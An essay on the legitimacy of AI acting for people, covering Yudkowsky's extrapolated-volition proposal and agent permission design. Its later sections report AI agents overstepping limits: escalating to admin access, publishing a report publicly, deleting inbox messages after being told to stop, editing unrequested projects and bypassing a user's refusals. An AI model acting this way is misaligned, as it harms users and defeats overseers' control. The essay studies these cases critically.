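He adds three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree, at a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

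Yudkowsky thought that people helping their friends should stay close to what those friends say they want, because people predict badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence. He imagined a genie that warns Fred that his wish is deadly, then grants it when Fred tells it to stop arguing. He saw little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred.

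### What the AI would do

The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Strong and settled wishes would count for more, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill their lives with them. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut down.

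Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting procedure. The AI would work out what people would want a superintelligence to be, then replace itself with that, or with nothing if they would rather not have one. He thought this was safer than writing in moral principles, because programmers who got their principles wrong would bind everyone to the mistake. He also thought it was fairer. If members of al-Qaeda were building a superintelligence, he would advise them to distrust their present selves and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He expected them to give him the same advice, so he thought he should follow it too.

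He said he wanted to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He hoped the AI would provide emergency help and perhaps a few background rules, leaving people to run their own lives. As they grew wiser, their votes would come closer to what they would want on reflection, and voting could take over.

Until the final launch, the programmers could stop the AI but not adjust its conclusions to suit themselves. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky expected even a good future to horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. A judge who rejected everything shocking would let today's attitudes block a good future, but without a judge there might be nobody to notice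 a real disaster.

Yudkowsky later became more cautious. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed, recommends the procedure only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. It says that developers' first advanced AI should do some limited task instead. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that people of present human intelligence probably should not try to build such a system at all, even after long deliberation. His doubts are about whether anyone could do it safely, and they leave open whether it would be legitimate if someone could.

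### The argument for legitimacy

A defender could argue as follows:

1. People are often mistaken, so a superintelligence that did exactly what they asked would harm them.
2. What they would want on reflection is more truly theirs than what they ask for now.
3. An AI that acted only on what they would want on reflection would be carrying out their will, and not its own or its makers'.
4. Someone who carries out another person's will serves her and does not rule her.
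5. So the AI could legitimately act for humankind without asking first.

Yudkowsky claims less than this. He says that his procedure "has no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change their opinions to fit its results. But he also says that humanity would never be handing its destiny to an external god. That claim is hard to defend without something like the third and fourth premises.

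Few people would deny the first premise. On the second, Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of such views by two intuitions, that a person's good is linked to her own motivations and that her fully informed motivations improve on her uninformed ones. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is none in the fridge. You bring her lemonade because you think she would want it if she knew the juice had run out. But she can still say she would rather have water.

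### Whether there is one answer

A person who thinks for longer may reach different conclusions depending on what she experiences first. A woman torn between her religion and her doubts might become a nun if she first met a wise priest, or an atheist if she first met a foolish one. Either way, she would know more than she does now and might be glad of how she had changed.

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that it is unworkable to identify a person's good with what she would want if fully informed. In an essay on the website LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author considered whether four of Sobel's objections also apply to extrapolating one person's wishes. The first is that there would be too many voices, because a person's outlook changes over time and her idealised selves at different times would give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and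 combining them requires some way to trade off their views.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the woman, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and make deals. This would produce an answer, but the answer would depend on who had a seat. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

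The programmers would also have to decide which changes of mind count. Arbital notes that a pattern of rotating spirals might in effect hack a human brain, and that the extrapolation must distinguish such tricks from valid arguments. That distinction is easy to draw for spirals, but much harder for a moving sermon or the approval of one's friends.

Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and he was content with any that gave people a good place to live. This may be a reasonable attitude to the outcome, but it weakens the third premise, because if several futures all count as what people would want, the programmers' choice of procedure helps decide which one people get. He thought the programmers could try perhaps three procedures but not sixteen, because picking a favourite from that many would be a way of getting what they wanted themselves.

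Defenders have a better reply: the AI need act only where every sensible extrapolation agrees. Arbital gives the example of people who would never agree about pizza toppings but would all object to being turned into paperclips. The AI should prevent that and let people choose their own toppings. This reply works well for emergencies but less well for designing the AI's successor, because informed people disagree deeply about how to live under any government, let alone one run by a superintelligence.

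### Whether the better self is still her

Sobel's next two objections, as crazy88 and the co-author present them, assume that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unfit to judge another. The ideal adviser would therefore have to live each possible life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may not convey what it was like to live it, and the process might drive her mad. A parliament avoids these problems because no member has to live every life, but this also means that no member could compare them all.

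The fourth objection is that the adviser, after experiencing something close to perfection, might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, as people sometimes think about the life they would have after a severe brain injury. crazy88 and the co-author admit that a parliament does not clearly solve this, but add that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to learn what people value, whereas a philosopher defining value has to get every case right. That is a fair reply to some objections, but even a small error would matter if the AI acted on advice like this.

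Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asked whether such an adviser could judge between a person's possible lives, and whether the person should listen. One of two arguments that Norlin (1995) describes in a review of the article is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. For example, a woman who freely tells her friends their faults would need more empathy to fully grasp how they feel. Her ideal adviser has that empathy, but she may not care what such a different woman would want. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it.

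The other argument is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity is partly choosing what sort of person to become. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that the arguments apply only to an adviser with full information. Rosati might accept a view that asked what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing.

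Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's existing motivations can include ideals about what sort of person to be. If so, an adviser who shares her ideals is less of a stranger. Yudkowsky's third kind of change takes such ideals into account. This is why it seems right to leave Steve's murder out of what Fred wants, since Fred already believes that hatred is no reason to kill.

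The second premise is therefore most plausible when the AI extrapolates only a short distance, so that a person would recognise the wish as hers once someone explained it. But an AI limited in this way could do little more than a well-informed friend. The further it extrapolates, the more it can achieve, but the weaker its claim to be acting on her will. Yudkowsky's answer was to limit more distant extrapolated selves mostly to forbidding things. Forbidding can still be a serious use of power. He suggested that future people might regard sending children to school as a crime, as we now regard slavery. If an AI closed the schools for that reason and parents could not understand why, it would be hard to deny that the AI was ruling them.

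### Who is counted

The starting procedure counts every living human and nobody else. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that this leaves out animals and any digital minds that can suffer. The standard reply is that if animals deserve protection, people would realise this on reflection, and the AI would protect them. Moret compares relying on this to extrapolating only the wishes of men. Men might on reflection care about women as much as about themselves, but women could reasonably refuse to take that chance. He thinks the risk is even greater for animals, given how people treat them on factory farms.

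Arbital responds that animals' extrapolated wishes might be so strange that we would regret including them. It concedes that the same reasoning could justify counting only the people who build the AI. It answers that people can protest and withdraw their support if the builders leave them out, while animals and the dead cannot. But it also counts babies and tribes who have never heard of AI, arguing that ignoring powerless people would be unkind. It is hard to see why that argument would apply only to humans.

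A reader's comment on the same page lists other ways of counting, such as giving weight to everyone who has ever lived, to future generations, or to people in proportion to their present influence. The commenter adds that equal weights may be a poor choice if the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who could start one. Moret, citing Seth Baum, notes that designers cannot leave the AI to work out whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. The AI needs these answers before it can ask people anything.

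### People who disagree

Yudkowsky admits that the procedure could turn out badly for a minority. If 80% of people would on reflection be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture minds. A correspondent who thought that some rights should not depend on a majority asked him about this. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want to be bound by a right that only a small minority recognised. The man said no, it should bind only the people who recognised it. Yudkowsky answered that this would already be a decision about how everyone should live, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world.

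He also considered giving each person an AI that followed her own extrapolated wishes. His main objection was that this could not be undone. A collective procedure could later give individuals control, but individuals acting separately could not change the rules that divided control among them. He worried about babies too, because what a baby wants at six months may not include growing into an adult.

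Arbital later suggested a safeguard in which the AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and use the result to approve or reject what everyone else would want. If the contributors would reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI would shut down. This might stop a cruel majority, but it gives the people who built and paid for the AI a veto that nobody else has.

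Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals to give an AI, found a more precise problem in the use of a parliament to combine everyone's wishes. In one version, if the members fail to agree, the AI picks one of them at random to be dictator. Suppose that 99% of people would create a good future for everyone, worth 1 to each of them, and 1% would create a hell for everybody else, worth −100. An empty future is worth 0. For the majority, the expected value of letting the draw go ahead is

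0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The majority would therefore be slightly better off accepting an empty future than risking the random draw. This lets the 1% demand almost everything in return for not insisting on the draw, and they have this power only because they want to hurt people. In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the draw.

A different rule for failed negotiations would remove this flaw, but Cederborg's wider argument would still apply. When an AI serves a group, the group may want things done to one of its members, and her own wishes are only one person's among billions. He thinks each person needs a real say in whether the AI adopts wishes about her. Yudkowsky could reply that this is another right written in by programmers, but leaving it out would also be their decision, and it would let others settle what happens to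 her.

### Consent that people ought to have given

Murphy (1999), writing about well-being, noticed that Rosati's objection resembles Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls's hypothetical contract, except that an imaginary better self replaces the imaginary contractors. Even an AI that gave people a world fitting their deepest commitments would satisfy only non-alienation, because those people would not have made the final decision.

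The American philosopher David Estlund offers a different way to justify authority without actual consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells a passenger to help the injured and do as she says. The passenger refuses. Estlund thinks that because it was wrong to refuse, the refusal has no effect, and the passenger is under her authority just as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent. It depends on whether the passenger was morally free to refuse, so predicting what he would have said cannot establish it.

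Critics doubt that the example depends on consent. The passenger already had a duty to help injured people, and the attendant knew best how to organise the help, which may be enough to explain why he should have obeyed. It also doesn't generally follow that someone who ought to have agreed is in the same position as someone who did. If a man should have promised to drive his sister to hospital and didn't, he has behaved badly but has not broken a promise. Daniel Koltonski argued in 2013 that the principle undermines itself. It depends on what the passenger ought to do if offered a choice about whether to come under the attendant's authority. But if the principle is right, he is already under her authority whenever refusing would be wrong, so he never has that choice.

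Even if Estlund is right about the attendant, his principle would justify only part of what Yudkowsky proposed. If a superintelligence could stop a plague or an attack by another AI, it might well be wrong to refuse its help. But the attendant's authority covers bandages and stretchers and ends when the ambulances arrive. People could refuse to let her design a new constitution without doing wrong, even if she would do it well. Estlund insists that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule, and that political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Many reasonable people would not accept that a machine's model of their better selves represents them.

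### Simulated voters

A smaller version of the idea would leave countries and parliaments much as they are but let software vote for citizens. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that each person could have a software agent that learned their views and voted on laws in place of elected politicians. He and two colleagues later fine-tuned language models on Brazilians' choices among policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individuals' other choices better than a rule that assumed people agree with every proposal of the candidate on their side of politics.

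In a 2025 paper, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind also had models deliberate. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for particular participants in a group trying to agree on a statement, and judged each stand-in by whether the group's procedure would reach the same result with it as with the person.

The largest test of such stand-ins is less encouraging. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing Americans with their "digital twins", models given detailed information about each person. The twins reproduced people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but models given only demographic facts were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher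 incomes and moderate politics.

An electorate of such twins would give everyone one vote, but it would misreport the votes of poor people and people with unusual views more often than those of others. The total might still be right if the mistakes cancelled out, as when one twin wrongly votes yes and another wrongly votes no. That would be good enough for a poll, but both people would have a vote on record that they oppose.

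### Whose vote it is

Suppose Maya's city votes on a rent cap while she is on a flight, and her AI twin correctly predicts that she would vote for it. If she had told the twin to vote for the cap, and the law allowed this, it would be delivering her vote much as the post does. If she had told it to support anything that would make renting cheaper, it would have a mandate. Rousseau would object to giving even a human deputy such a mandate, but Maya would at least have set its terms and could withdraw it. If she had told the twin nothing and it voted for the cap, the city would be counting an accurate prediction as a vote.

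Voting resembles consenting in this respect, because a vote is an act meant to change what others may do. Supporters of the cap who forget to vote have not voted for it, and officials do not add their names afterwards. Maya might also have chosen not to vote, perhaps because she thought people about to leave the city should not decide. A twin that works out how she would vote if she voted takes that choice away from her. A better twin could predict that she would abstain and leave her vote out, but she would still have had no part in the decision.

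If the twins also deliberate, they might persuade one another of something the citizens they represent have never considered. This resembles, on a small scale, people growing up together in a simulation. Maya would land to find that her twin had changed its position on the cap after an exchange with a builder's twin. The same argument might have persuaded her, but she has not heard it, so she could not explain to her neighbours why she had supposedly changed sides.

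Predictions can be useful in politics without replacing votes. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and puts forward the one that wins a simulated election. The members criticise the statement, the system revises it, and they judge the result, so a bad prediction wastes some of their time but does not commit them to anything.

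Democratic governments cannot claim everyone's consent either. People who voted for the losing side live under laws they opposed, and children live under laws they could not vote on. A defender of Yudkowsky might therefore say that he asks for no more than governments already take. But the losers had votes that counted equally under rules they could know in advance, and they can try to vote the government out at the next election. As Pitkin thought, the people represented have to be able to judge their representative for themselves.

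Yudkowsky's AI would not give living people that power. The AI would give some weight to their present wishes, but it could overrule those wishes if it predicted that people would be horrified later. He expected voting to take over once people's decisions matched what they would want on reflection, but the AI would judge when they matched. Like a guardian who decides when his ward is wise enough to dismiss him, the AI might be honest and kind, but people would not control when its authority over them ended.

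People could instead vote on whether to start such an AI. If most of the world's adults understood the proposal and approved it, the programmers would have a much better claim to act for humanity than if they had only predicted that result. But the mandate would be very unusual, because nobody could foresee its results and a later vote might not be able to revoke it. The majority also could not give away the rights of those who voted against it. A vote to let an AI fight one epidemic for two years, under a parliament that could switch it off, would be much closer to the authority voters already give.

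## When an AI agent should ask and when it may act

A narrow purpose, a time limit and an off switch would also make sense for Maya's own agent. Its developers then have to decide how often it should consult her. Feng and colleagues treat this as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities, because a developer can make even a very capable agent check with its user before each step. Applied to a search for a flat, their five levels would look like this:

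1. Operator: Maya plans the search. The agent helps when she asks, and acts on its own suggestions only once she approves them.
2. Collaborator: Maya and the agent divide the work, and she can edit its plan or take over any part of it.
3. Consultant: the agent runs the search and asks about her preferences as it goes. She can pause it and request changes.
4. Approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Maya can specify beforehand which actions need her approval.
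5. Observer: the agent decides everything. Maya can read a log of what it does and shut it down in an emergency.

An agent that asks Maya to approve each act belongs near the operator end of the scale, and one with a mandate roughly at the approver level. An agent that acts and then tells her is closest to the observer level, though an observer can only stop the agent, not reverse what it has done. An agent that never tells her falls outside the scale, because even an observer can read a log.

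### Approving each act

If Maya reads an agent's request to accept the lease in Mill Lane and approves it, she has in effect given an order. No design gives the agent clearer authority than asking for approval first, but this works only if she reads the request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

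Anthropic also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, each tester saw a permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but this was equally true at the start of a session, so it does not explain why refusals fell.

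Programmers describe the same habit in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he would not read anything. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and relied on self-reports, so actual attention may well be lower.

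A tired "yes" may still permit the act, but it is poor evidence of what the person wants in general. If Maya approves 50 viewings without looking at them, a developer should not conclude that she has handed over decisions about viewings, let alone leases.

### A mandate with limits

A mandate needs Maya's attention only once, when she has time to think, so it is the natural remedy for approval fatigue if people are willing to write one.

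Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and reading private information.

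The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. Only the difference from the group asked to approve every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the reason for the lower rate is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of them had decided little in advance. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15.

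It is less clear why the people who set some rules approved so many extra actions. They agreed to 67% of those they were asked about, while the people who were asked to approve every action agreed to 40%. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected, though they reported feeling no more in control than the others. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and nobody had real money or messages at stake.

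Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even if the user is happy to have it done. In the third group, the agent asked 31 people whether it could ring the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes. Someone who understands such a request and agrees to it has authorised something new, so the agent does not wrong her by going ahead. The study therefore provides better evidence about how readily people extend an agent's authority when it asks than about agents that act without authority. Participants were firmer about privacy. Ten of the group's 35 members chose "never" for private information, and the group set only six other "never" rules.

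A firm rule also has to be enforced. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences to apply a user's rules to them. In a simulated test of "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Instructions in ordinary language can fail more dramatically. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop.

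In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined 12 open-source programs for AI companions and assistants and found the same difference between rules in code and rules in words. If a user of one companion declines a game, the code lengthens the wait before the next invitation. One of the assistants has only a written instruction not to repeat declined offers, so a refusal lasts as long as the language model follows the instruction. Users of the two programs would probably not notice this difference in conversation.

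An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than its user wanted. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests until the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether that approach respected his refusals. Refusal, like consent, has a scope, and a single "deny" button does not let the user specify it. The researchers suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires their password, since forbidding the agent only to open the password file would leave it other ways to get the password.

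### Acting and then telling her

Suppose the agent moves a dentist's appointment to make room for a viewing, then sends Maya a message with an "undo" button. She can now ratify the change or reject it, but if she doesn't respond, she hasn't ratified it. An undo button therefore works best when the agent already has a mandate, or for small matters where pressing it puts everything back.

Many actions cannot be fully undone. Once the landlord has turned away the other applicant, cancelling Maya's lease would affect people who relied on it. Disclosed information is even harder to take back. Feng, Xiao and Shen also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One companion revealed its user's occupation in a forum post. She had the post changed, but that could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read it.

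Nearly all the practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain wider powers. But disclosure can't be undone, even if the files are unchanged, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Notifying people can also burden them. Most practitioners (57.9%) wanted lasting records of what their agents do, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or stopped reading an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. Someone who ignores permission requests may also ignore messages sent after the agent has acted.

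### Acting without telling her

An agent that acts without notifying the user has authority only if it has an earlier mandate or a justification that does not depend on the user's will, such as an emergency. If it makes a mistake, Maya can't complain, correct the mistake or tell the agent to stop, because she doesn't know it has acted. Feng and colleagues see a case for fully autonomous agents where a person's involvement would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world, but neither condition applies to a housing search.

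People sometimes welcome acts they never requested. One of the women in *A Life of Its Own* had once mentioned her regret about a school she did not attend. Later, a timer started her AI companion and it looked up the school's website without being asked. She was deeply moved when she found out. But looking at a public website commits nobody to anything, and a letter to the school in her name might have.

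### A calculation

Feng, Xiao and Shen cite a principle from research on computer interfaces, that a system should interrupt someone only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. For an agent, this gives a simple rule. Let p be the chance that its guess about what the user wants is right, L the loss if the guess is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting her. The agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

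As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Maya's agent is about to book a removal van for Saturday and is 95% sure that Saturday suits her, so p = 0.95. If it is wrong, she will lose a cancellation fee and an hour on the phone, which she would find about as bad as 40 interruptions. So L = 40 and c = 1, and

(1 − 0.95) × 40 = 2.

Since 2 is greater than 1, the agent should ask. It should book without asking only if it is more than 97.5% sure. Because the agent estimates p itself, it will ask too rarely if it is overconfident.

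The rule assumes that Maya will notice a mistake if the agent asks. If she notices only half the time, asking saves her 1 on average, which just offsets the annoyance of being interrupted. If she caught wrong bookings as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, asking would save her about 0.27, which would not be worth the interruption. Each question may also make her less attentive to the next. These are good reasons to ask seldom, and about things that matter.

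Suppose the agent is never wrong, so p = 1. The left side of the rule is then 0 × L, which is zero however large L is. If interrupting Maya burdens her at all, the agent will never ask her about a van, a lease or a marriage. The rule counts only the harm of wrong guesses, so it leaves out sovereignty, which gives Maya a complaint even when the guess is right.

One repair is to add a term S for the importance of her making this decision herself, so that the agent asks when

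(1 − p) × L + S > c.

For the van, S might be zero. If S were 10 for a lease, the agent would ask even when it was certain of the answer. This is an improvement, but a large enough c still outweighs S. When Maya is over the Atlantic, she is so hard to reach that c is enormous, and under this rule the agent would sign. This is the wrong result because the rule leaves out a third option, which is to do nothing.

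A better rule would settle the agent's authority before calculating anything:

1. If Maya has authorised the agent to decide the matter, it uses the calculation to judge when to check with her.
2. If she has not, it asks, and waits for her answer.
3. If it cannot reach her, it leaves the matter alone, unless a small and reversible step would prevent serious harm, as when it turned off the leaking boiler.
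4. If she has refused, it may tell her why it disagrees, but it does not act.

Under this rule, the agent may sign in the order and mandate versions of Maya's story but not in the prediction or override versions, so she would lose some flats she would have liked. An agent could reduce that loss by using its predictions to suggest mandates. After Maya has carefully considered and approved several viewings, it might ask whether she would like it to book similar ones by itself. If she says yes, it has her authority as well as a good prediction.

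### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 31.8% of answers were "none". Across all the tasks, only 15% of answers were "all of it".

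Some participants distinguished, in their own words, between doing a task and deciding it. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise such answers, but they found an explicit wish to review, approve or control the result in only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers they could classify. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so people may have taken their right to approve the result for granted. Even so, these answers are weaker evidence that people care about sovereignty than the paper's discussion suggests.

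One user let her AI companion act freely in most things but required it to ask before paying for a takeaway. Another restricted her companion to reading files after it had changed some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Practitioners tended to judge a request by its purpose, and 67.3% said they were less likely to grant one that did not fit the task. This agrees with the view that people consent to acts under a description.

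After accounting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that a task's importance to a person's long-term well-being or identity did not predict how much of it she would hand over. This fits less well with Scanlon's account, which suggests that people should be most reluctant to delegate choices that express who they are. Trust in the agent was a much better predictor, and each extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it.

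One interpretation is that people mostly care about whether the agent will do the job well, that is, about the instrumental value of choosing. But someone might distrust an AI with her emotional troubles because they are so personal, in which case the measure of trust would capture some of the effect of identity. It is also puzzling that people wanted to hand over the whole task most often in communication (25.3%), since a message to a friend seems as good an example of representative value as an anniversary present. The average, though, covers five different tasks, and people may feel differently about delegating a translation than about delegating an apology.

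Some users want their AI companion to act for itself rather than as their proxy. One worked hard to connect her companion to email so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She thought of the correspondence as part of the companion's own life. If it promised a pen pal something, it might not be acting for any principal, even though the account and the software were hers.

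### Stopping a task that has been passed on

Maya can normally withdraw a mandate, but this becomes difficult once her agent has passed part of the work to other agents. Suppose it asks a second company's agent to arrange references, and that agent asks a third agent to collect her payslips and pay a deposit. Maya then changes her mind and tells her own agent to stop.

Her agent has to know which other agents are involved, and the second agent has to pass the message to the third before the third pays. Each agent also has to accept that Maya is entitled to stop it. This is not obvious, because the second agent took its request from Maya's agent, which is therefore its user in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's sense, and the third has probably never dealt with Maya.

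*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, lists four things a person needs to oversee an agent effectively: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Maya has the authority but may lack the other three. She might see only that the references are ready, while another company holds the record of how its agent obtained them. A record of every step would help her trace the payslips, but the experts warn that such records can become a form of surveillance.

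Developers could make permissions expire unless somebody renews them, so that if a "stop" message were lost, the agents' authority would still end, though later. They could also require every agent in the chain to check that the original mandate is still in force before paying or signing anything. Neither measure would recover payslips that a landlord already has.

### Staying within authorised scope

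Developers publish rules for how their models should behave when instructions don't cover a situation. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. Like the implied authority of a human agent, this approach allows a model to do what its assigned task requires but gives it no reason to take on tasks nobody assigned.

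Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* allows Claude to disagree openly when someone with proper authority stops it, but not to resist by lying or sabotage. Withdrawing an agent's mandate has no effect unless the agent follows some rule like this.

However, leading models did not reliably stay within their authorised scope in 2026. Anthropic describes an internal case where Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The automated check stopped both attempts. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, it found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested.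 The rates are presumably much lower in ordinary sessions.

Because models sometimes ignore their limits, developers need to enforce the most important ones outside the model. Anthropic's check, for example, is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway must turn the check off or run the command herself. The decision is still hers, but she can't make it by clicking a button without thinking.

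In October, Anthropic announced that the automated check would, by default, replace asking users to approve each action in most of its Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming. Going by Anthropic's figures, this should prevent more harm than asking tired people to approve everything. But a check that screens mainly for dangerous actions may let through a harmless one that the user never authorised, such as accepting an invitation she would have liked to consider first.
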